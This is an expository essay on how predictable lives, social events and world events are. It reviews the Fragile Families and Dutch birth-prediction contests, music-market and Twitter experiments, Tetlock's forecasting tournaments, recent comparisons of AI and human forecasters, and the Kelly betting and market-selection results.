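Yan and Rahal object to describing lives as hard to predict without saying what information the predictor has. They divide prediction error further, into mistakes in the model, poor measurement of the inputs, poor measurement of the outcome, and true randomness. Nobody knows what will be measurable in future, so in their view nobody can know the practical limit on accuracy or how close we are to it.

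Lundberg and colleagues already define irreducible error relative to the recorded features, so the two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about how accurate predictions will be. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be the norm for surveys of this kind. Yan and Rahal say administrative records and children's essays are beginning to allow high accuracy.

Essays can contain information that a standard survey leaves out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its title states the main result. But cognitive ability and education are fairly stable, so predicting them well does not show that essays would help predict a layoff or an eviction.

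Much of what researchers can predict about people's lives seems to be predictable because it changes little over time. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the Fragile Families data and trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03. The highest scores were for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and body mass index (0.59), and household income (0.53). For height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the model chosen from thousands.

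Outcomes that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest, probably because combining answers cancels out some of the noise in each. Similarly, averaging Charles's grades over several years would have given less weight to his term in the basement.

For the median outcome, the chosen model scored only 0.01 higher than a regression on a single variable. It did worse than that regression on 31% of outcomes, even though the regression was one of the candidate models. Data from about 2,000 families were too few to identify the best model reliably. The low scores therefore include learning error and do not establish the best score possible.

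### Four million records against one question

National registers can provide millions of cases. In 2024, 147 researchers entered a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*.

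In one part of the contest, teams trained their models on survey data from 987 people. In the other, they used the official records of about four million people, which covered income, work, education, housing and family, in many cases back to 1995. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Prediction | F1, survey | F1, registers |
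|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, sex, partner, children and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on whether and when people said they intended to have a child | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Life-sequence model | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Language model that read each life as text | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The best entry in each part used decision trees, a well-established method. The life-sequence model was a version of life2vec, which treats a life as a series of recorded events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a series of words. Such models can make records easier to use. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility with Pretrained Transformers* (2025) found that turning each person's records into text helped deal with inconsistent codes and very large numbers of categories. In the Dutch contest, however,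 neither approach predicted outcomes more accurately than the decision trees did.

The gap between the best entries and the first regression is probably smaller than it looks. That regression predicted a birth only when its estimated chance was above 50%, which is rare when only 15% of people have a child. Several teams chose a lower cut-off to raise their F1.

The scores for the survey and the registers are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey group had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. When the organisers adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the best survey entry's score fell to 0.63. They also tested both winning models on the same 395 people, and the survey model still had the lower squared error. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. When the researchers removed those answers, the other survey variables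 could not make up for them.

More records would not have closed the gap, because the best register model improved little after about 100,000 people. Its F1 was 0.50 when it learned from as few people as the survey model did, and 0.59 when it learned from four million. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people who had both kinds of data. So each source held information that the other lacked, and poor measurement explains part of the error in both.

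Richer data therefore helped, though by much less than the number of records might suggest. Predictions from few kinds of input can be far worse. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* predicted how long people would live from basic social and demographic facts, with an R² of 0.013. Most of its predictions were between 76 and 82 years. This result applies only to those inputs, and medical records might allow much better predictions.

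### How much of childbearing is chance

Births are useful for studying this question because medical research has measured some of the chance involved. A couple trying for a child may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails.

Sivak and colleagues used this research to simulate a population in which only age, partnership, a fixed intention and chance determined who had a child. They then trained a model on everyone's age, partnership and intention. Because chance was the only other influence on the simulated births, the model's remaining errors gave an estimate of the ceiling on predictive accuracy.

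The estimate depends on how many births result from failed contraception. If such births make up 1% of the total, the highest possible F1 is about 0.94 for a group like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and if failed contraception caused all of those, the figures fall to 0.86 and 0.88. The best survey entry scored 0.76, below the lowest estimate. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, compared with between 83% and 99% at the simulated maximum.

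The real ceiling for a forecast made in 2020 is probably lower, because the simulated couples never separated, changed their minds or put off trying, whereas many real couples do. Nobody has measured how much of that researchers could have predicted with a better survey. On the other hand, some of the variation in fertility that the simulation treated as chance may have genetic or environmental causes that doctors could detect. The simulation is therefore only a partial answer to Yan and Rahal, since it shows how much uncertainty one well-studied process adds, given current medical knowledge, but does not explain the rest of the gap.

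### Eight copies of a music market

People copy one another, so a small early lead in popularity can grow. This adds a source of unpredictability that does not come from any one person's life. A record company sees each song released only once, so it cannot tell whether a hit was bound to succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times.

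They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate worlds and could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The researchers measured each song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the counts.

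The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads. In both versions, the most popular songs took a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

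We can calculate a minimum prediction error from these differences without any theory of musical taste. Suppose a song gets 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another. A single prediction of 6% for both worlds is off by four percentage points in each. No other single prediction has a smaller average error, because the two errors always add up to at least eight points, the difference between the results. So anyone who knows only what the worlds had in common will have an average error of at least half the average difference between worlds.

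Even this limit depends on the information available. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and the order in which they would arrive could have predicted how the worlds would differ. But nobody could have known that order in advance, because the researchers assigned visitors at random as they came. A forecaster who saw the first few hundred downloads could also have made a better prediction, but too late to help a company decide which song to record.

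The same sensitivity makes popularity easier to influence. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Someone who controls the displayed counts can therefore promote a song without being able to predict which songs would otherwise have succeeded.

### A perfect predictor of sharing

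In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar limit in how people share links on Twitter. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that each linked to one of 100 popular English-language websites. They then tried to predict how many reposts each post would get, using only information available before it appeared. They trained their models on the first three weeks of posts and tested them on the last week.

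Content features, including how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that user in the past raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. That measure of past success alone did almost as well as all the features together.

To find out how well anyone could predict a post's spread, the researchers built an artificial network of seven million users. In the simulation, a post spreads like a disease. Each person who shares it has a fixed chance of passing it on to each neighbour, set by the post's infectiousness. The researchers chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and ran each combination 1,000 times, simulating eight billion posts in total.

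The perfect predictor knows the starting user and the infectiousness exactly, and predicts the average size of the 1,000 runs. Its remaining error comes only from the luck of who passes the post on. Its score is

R² = 1 − (average variance between runs with the same start) / (variance across all posts).

The perfect predictor scored 0.93 when every post was equally infectious, at a level that reproduced the typical size seen on Twitter. Most of the differences in size then came from the starting users, who were among the predictor's inputs. The score fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2 new sharers per person, probably because the more infectious posts spread further and their final size varies much more from run to run.

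The predictor also did much worse when it had only a rough estimate of infectiousness. When infectiousness averaged 0.3, its R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30%. But the posts in that test were all equally infectious, so a forecaster who knew this could have ignored the estimate. The predictor lost accuracy because it relied on a bad estimate, and the highest accuracy possible stayed the same.

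Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is close to the 0.48 they achieved, but their results allow for a higher one. The ceiling in their simulation ranges from 0.60 to 0.93 depending on how much infectiousness varies between posts, and they did not measure that variation in real posts. Their measures of content were also crude, mostly the website, the subject and the words of a headline. The simulation does show that predictions can have large errors even when everything about a post and its author is known.

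### Separating chance from poor measurement

If many different methods give similar results and adding cases no longer improves predictions, learning error is probably small. The remaining error could still come from chance or missing information. With a register of millions of people, researchers can measure this error directly for a few facts. Many Dutch residents share the same age, sex, partnership status and number of children, and the variation in outcomes within each such group is the irreducible error for those four facts. Researchers could then add a fifth fact and regroup people to see how much the error falls, but as they add more facts, the groups eventually become too small to measure the variation reliably.

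Researchers could help distinguish errors caused by later events from errors caused by facts a survey missed by varying the lead time, predicting grades at 15 from information up to age 9, then up to age 10, and so on. If accuracy rose steeply as they added newer information, events like the death of Bella's father would be a likely cause of the earlier errors. If accuracy was still poor a week before the end of term, the survey would probably be missing something that was already true of the child.

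Errors in measuring the outcome can also limit prediction. In the Fragile Families Challenge, children reported their own grades. If random mistakes made up a fifth of the variation in those reports, no one could have scored above 0.8, however predictable the real grades were. Using school records instead would raise that limit without any change in how the children lived.

If new kinds of data, such as health records or genetic tests, improve predictions for the same people, the earlier measurements were inadequate. If they don't, some other measurement still might. Stronger evidence for a low ceiling on predictive accuracy has to come from a random process that scientists understand, as with conception, or from repeated runs of the same situation. Identical twins who grow up together are close to a repeated run of the same childhood. As with the songs, a predictor that knows only their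 genes and shared home must make the same prediction for both twins, so its average error is at least half the difference between them.

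## How far ahead world events can be forecast

Nobody can rerun an election or a war, or find an identical one to compare it with. To find out how predictable such events are, researchers ask many people, and now many AI systems, for probabilities. Once the outcomes are known, they compare the forecasters with one another and with simple rules. The events are at least as predictable as the best score shows, but they could be much more predictable.

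### Scoring a probability

Most of these tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

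Overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. Suppose that only 70% of the events a forecaster rates at 90% actually happen. The average score is then

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25,

the same as answering 50% every time. A forecast of 70% would have averaged 0.21.

A score means little by itself because it depends on the questions. If 2% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives each one a 0% chance scores 0.02 without knowing anything about them. Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions at the same time, and the organisers of AI tests have not always ensured this.

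### The best forecasters, up to a year ahead

Philip Tetlock began testing experts' predictions about world politics in the 1980s. By 2003, 284 experts had made about 28,000 predictions, mostly about the next one to five years. Kokotajlo writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that they all did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that critics often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts had trouble beating base rates (how often such events usually happen) when predicting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators, but the results did not show that they were no better than chance. Their accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead, at a rate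 that depended on the region and the subject.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Most of the questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, such as whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, and each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work in teams.

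The superforecasters won by a wide margin. Kokotajlo reports that teams of ordinary volunteers beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10%, apparently measured by Brier score. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15–30%. Compounded, these margins put the superforecaster teams' error 39–50% below the crowd's. The project also did 25–30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information, so the analysts could have predicted more accurately from what they already knew.

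The best forecaster in the second year had a Brier score of 0.07, about what someone would get by being 93% confident in each forecast and right 93% of the time. (The tournament used a version of the score that gives figures twice as large.) About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so their success was not mostly luck.

Better forecasters could also predict further ahead. The threefold advantage in lead time that Sotala cited comes from this tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a different measure, how well forecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. On that measure, superforecasters did as well 300 days ahead as others did at 60. Skill therefore extended the useful lead time three- to fivefold, but the tournament had few questions that could show whether this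 advantage continues beyond a year.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked for forecasts over much longer periods. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues could score the last of these forecasts in 2022. They counted anyone who had worked on the subject professionally as an expert.

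| Subject and lead time | Share of events that happened | Brier score, base rate | Brier score, non-experts | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
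| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case the percentage in the second column. It is hard to beat because it uses percentages that nobody could have known in advance.

On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was half that of the base-rate forecast even at 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. On borders, expertise made no difference at any lead time. Both groups beat the base-rate forecast by about a third at five and ten years, but by only about an eighth at 25.

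The 25-year result for nuclear weapons is weaker evidence of long-range foresight than it looks. Each question was about whether something would happen at any time within the period, so anyone who foresaw in 1997 that Pakistan would soon test a bomb, as it did the next year, got credit at all three lead times. The 25-year forecasts covered five nuclear events, counting an event twice if both the 1988 and 1997 groups were asked about it. Four of the five happened within ten years of the forecast. The exception was North Korea's 2006 test, which came 18 years after the 1988 group's forecasts. Four of the nine border changes came more than ten years after the forecast, so the border questions are a better test of long-range foresight, and forecasters did worse on them.

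On the other hand, the forecasters were working in poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Many also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a chance f of happening in one period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

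If an event's probability per year is constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of their disagreement was noise. These forecasters were well below the limit of what can be predicted, so their results can't be used to locate it.

Some quantities are easier to predict decades ahead because they change slowly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others can't be checked because nobody kept collecting the necessary data.

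### AI forecasters catch up with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest are about data series such as economic statistics and share prices. Superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new ones. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty so that it can compare the two groups.

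*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters were ahead of every AI model in October 2025. Their adjusted Brier score was 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). AI had already passed the public by then, and the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd within a year, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). A straight-line projection suggested that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

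By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the best system, from Cassi AI, the test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the comparison depends on adjusting human scores that were two years old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new human round for the fall.

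The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
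| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed almost the whole gap with the professionals, and their small gain since then could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

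On 5 September, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than a direct comparison between teams.

All these live results are about the near future. Metaculus chose spring questions whose answers would become known between January and May. ForecastBench adds a system to its main table 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the system's first ranking can reflect only events from those 50 days.

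### Data series and one-off events

AI systems first matched superforecasters in May 2026, on questions about data series, where they can quickly look up records and calculate how often similar changes have happened. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, which uses only these questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports complaints that such questions reward access to data more than judgment.

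The market questions are mostly about one-off events. ForecastBench scores them on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), so answering 50% every time scores 50. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August Cassi's system led by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score had fallen, although their answers had not changed since 2024, because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Cassi's lead is about 0.005 on the Brier scale, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, so it could easily be chance.

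Metaculus found a similar pattern in the spring. The bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence. AI is now roughly as good as the professionals at forecasting one-off events too, but the evidence that it is better than them is much stronger for data series.

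The distinction is not always sharp, because a one-off question may depend on finding the right document. Preseen's system answered a question about an Ethiopian election by reading official results in Amharic, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. People often use judgment because they lack time for such research, so faster research can replace some of that judgment.

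### Competing with the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before their answers are due. The price is a forecast. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 36 cents, its price implies a chance of about 36%. A system can therefore do well by copying the price.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price significantly outperformed 442 of them. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the price, with Brier scores lower by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). But with so many entries, chance alone could produce about two results that good, and neither remained significant after Dominus corrected for the number of entries.

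Dominus thinks the superforecasters and Cassi deserve more weight because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by leading the same table.

ForecastBench also tests simple AI models with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9, so the models' forecasts were typically slightly less accurate than the price they were given. More elaborate systems that can search for news may do much better without the price.

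The prices also show how quickly information about the near future arrives. Across 3,175 questions, the ten-day-old prices had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer prices had a score of 0.077, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error.

### Leaked answers and easy questions

Many earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search engine may return an article written after the event. Instructing the model to disregard the outcome does not solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to forecast as if they had not learned the answer.

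Even a small leak can decide a close comparison. In one backtest, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. Leaks could have produced that difference by letting the system answer 3% of the questions perfectly, assuming those questions were of average difficulty. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, but the share of questions affected could be higher because a system may read many results for each question.

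Live tests have different weaknesses. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. Many other questions are easy to score but not very important, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Brier score gives these questions the same weight as questions about whether a war will start.

The Brier score also penalizes extreme confidence less than log loss does. If a catastrophe happens, forecasts that gave it a 1% and a 10% chance get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81, but log losses of 4.6 and 2.3 nats. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but a war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend log loss for questions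 about disasters.

Governments and companies often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around November 2025, AI systems did much worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI systems were worse than superforecasters. Researchers can test AI systems on conditional questions with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

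### Does skill stop paying at long lead times?

Barak and Edelman expected the advantage of sophisticated forecasters to grow with lead time and then shrink. Tetlock's long-range results loosely fit this pattern. The nuclear experts' Brier score was no better than the base rate's at five years, 0.06 better at ten and 0.05 better at 25. On borders, the experts' advantage at the same lead times was 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02. But these differences are based on only a handful of events, and part of the rise at ten years occurred because so few countries declared nuclear weapons in the first five.

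The results show that skill can help forecasters more than a few years ahead. The nuclear experts beat other educated people by 0.03 at both 10 and 25 years. The border experts had no advantage even at five years, so distance in time cannot explain why they failed to beat non-experts. How much skill helps depends on both how far ahead the forecast is and whether the subject has stable causes that an expert can learn.

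The evidence on AI forecasting covers only events up to a few months ahead. So far, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human teams, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have little advantage over trained people. But AI reached that level so recently that it is too early to tell whether it will stay there.

Forecasts about AI suggest that good forecasters can still improve. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI solved one with a proof about fluid flow. A single surprise at 5% is weak evidence, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters may have made one mistake that affected many related questions, since faster progress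 than expected would make all those forecasts too low.

### Signs that a forecaster is near the ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example by capping teams' spending on players. The sports markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50%, while Metaculus professionals' score was 0.13 better on their questions. Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than top humans at about 70%, but the estimates of how much better rest on loose analogies with other fields, such as chess.

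Disagreement between forecasters gives firmer evidence. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities a and b for an event whose outcome is x. The score of their average is

((a + b)/2 − x)² = ½(a − x)² + ½(b − x)² − ¼(a − b)².

If two forecasters each have an average Brier score of 0.15 and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.14, which is better. Neither forecaster is therefore predicting as well as their combined information allows. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the best single bot had room to improve. Adding many weaker bots made the team worse.

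Predictable errors are another sign that forecasts can still improve. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that adjusting bots' probabilities for their usual overconfidence or underconfidence lowered their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in early 2025. The best possible forecaster would show no such pattern. Their revisions would also be unpredictable, because anyone who knew that a forecast was likely to rise next week should raise it now.

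The strongest sign that forecasting had reached a limit would be several systems, built on different models and using different sources, settling at the same score and giving nearly the same probabilities. More computing, better search and newer models would also no longer improve their scores. The systems would have to work without seeing the market price or one another's forecasts, since copying can also make them agree. So far AI and human teams have converged on similar scores, but AI was still improving quickly until the spring, and one flat season is too short to show a plateau. Even a lasting plateau would show only how well those systems can forecast with the information available to them.

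Finding the limit of long-range forecasting would ordinarily take decades. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how researchers might avoid this wait by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it to forecast them. They could then score thousands of long-range forecasts at once and find the lead time at which stronger models stop doing better than weaker ones. This would work only if the training data contained no hint of the later events.

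## When being better than rivals is enough

To win a contest, a forecaster only has to be more accurate than its rivals, even if all of them are far from the limit of what can be predicted. Even the small difference that now separates the scores of the best human and AI forecasters could therefore matter. The economist Armen Alchian applied this idea to firms in 1950. As Blume and Easley report in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Alchian compared business to a race, where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

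### How a small edge compounds

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works out how much a small edge is worth to someone who bets repeatedly. In its example, a gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before betting closes. The teams are evenly matched and every bet pays even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can bet everything on each game and double the money each time.

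Suppose the wire is right only 55% of the time. Betting everything on every game still gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.25% chance of having any money after ten games. Kelly showed that the money grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes a fixed share of it each time, which is 10% for this wire. The money then typically doubles about every 138 games. With probability one, a gambler who follows this rule eventually gets permanently ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share. The growth rate, 0.0072 bits per game, equals the mutual information between the wire and the result, the same quantity that measured the value of filming the coin in the air.

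The same reasoning applies to two bettors who disagree. They buy tickets that pay $1 if a particular outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Under Kelly's rule, each bettor divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they believe, whatever the tickets cost. Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x, a(x) and b(x) the two bettors' probabilities, and m(x) the ticket price. If x happens, the first bettor's wealth changes by a factor of a(x)/m(x) and the second's by b(x)/m(x). The price cancels when we divide one by the other, so the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of a(x)/b(x). Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the average growth of the logarithm of this ratio per round:

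Σ p(x) ln [a(x)/b(x)] = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/b(x)] − Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/a(x)].

The right side is the second bettor's relative entropy from the truth minus the first's. The entropy of the event cancels because both bettors face the same randomness. So although a low ceiling on predictability limits how often either bettor can be right, the more accurate one can still pull ahead.

Take an event with a true chance of 55% in every round. One bettor believes the chance is 54% and the other believes it is 50%. Neither can call more than 55% of rounds correctly on average, and their expected Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.2476 and 0.2500. Each time the event happens, the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 in favour of the better bettor. Each time it doesn't, the factor is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

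0.55 ln 1.08 + 0.45 ln 0.92 ≈ 0.0048 per round.

The table shows what happens if they start with equal wealth.

| Rounds | Wealth ratio if the event happens in 55% of rounds | Chance that the better bettor is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 1,000 | About 120 | 97% |
| 10,000 | About 10²¹ | Almost 100% |

The result after ten rounds is mostly luck. The average lead, measured as a logarithm, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number, so skill eventually matters more than luck.

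Smaller differences take much longer to show. A bettor who knew that the chance was exactly 55% would beat one who believed it was 54%, but after 1,000 rounds the typical ratio would be only 1.2 to 1. It would take about 35,000 rounds for the first bettor to be ahead 97% of the time.

A bettor who believed the event had a 65% chance would call every round the same way as the one who believed 54%, and would also be right 55% of the time. But this overconfident bettor would stake so much on the event that after 1,000 rounds the bettor who believed 50% would typically be about 11 million times richer. A bettor who put no money on an outcome that then happened would lose everything in that round.

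### When bettors trade with each other

Kelly's gambler can keep getting richer as long as someone offers even money, but in a closed market the better bettor can win only what the others have to lose. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if every trader follows Kelly's rule, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. So if two traders with equal wealth put an event's probability at 54% and 50%, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at 52 cents.

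After 1,000 typical rounds, the better trader owns about 99% of the money and the price is almost 54 cents. The better trader's wealth has not quite doubled, and it is 120 times the rival's mainly because the rival has lost about 98% of their money. That leaves almost nothing more for the better trader to win.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal starting wealth and random, fixed beliefs about the chance of an event. After 15 rounds in which the event happened ten times, the richest traders were those who believed its chance was about two thirds. Wealth had moved between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would have moved probability between hypotheses. The price therefore closely followed how often the event had happened so far, even though no trader changed their beliefs.

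The price's total log loss is at most ln(1/w) nats higher than any given trader's, where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the difference is at most 4.6 nats over any number of rounds. Solomonoff's predictor satisfies the same kind of bound, with each program's starting weight in place of a trader's starting share of the wealth.

### Do accurate traders always win?

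The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets shift wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. Kelly's result supports it only for traders who follow one betting rule, whereas real traders choose how much to spend and how much risk to take. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a more general version in which traders choose how much to save. Traders who predict accurately prosper and drive out those who do not, provided that all traders give future consumption the same weight relative to present consumption.

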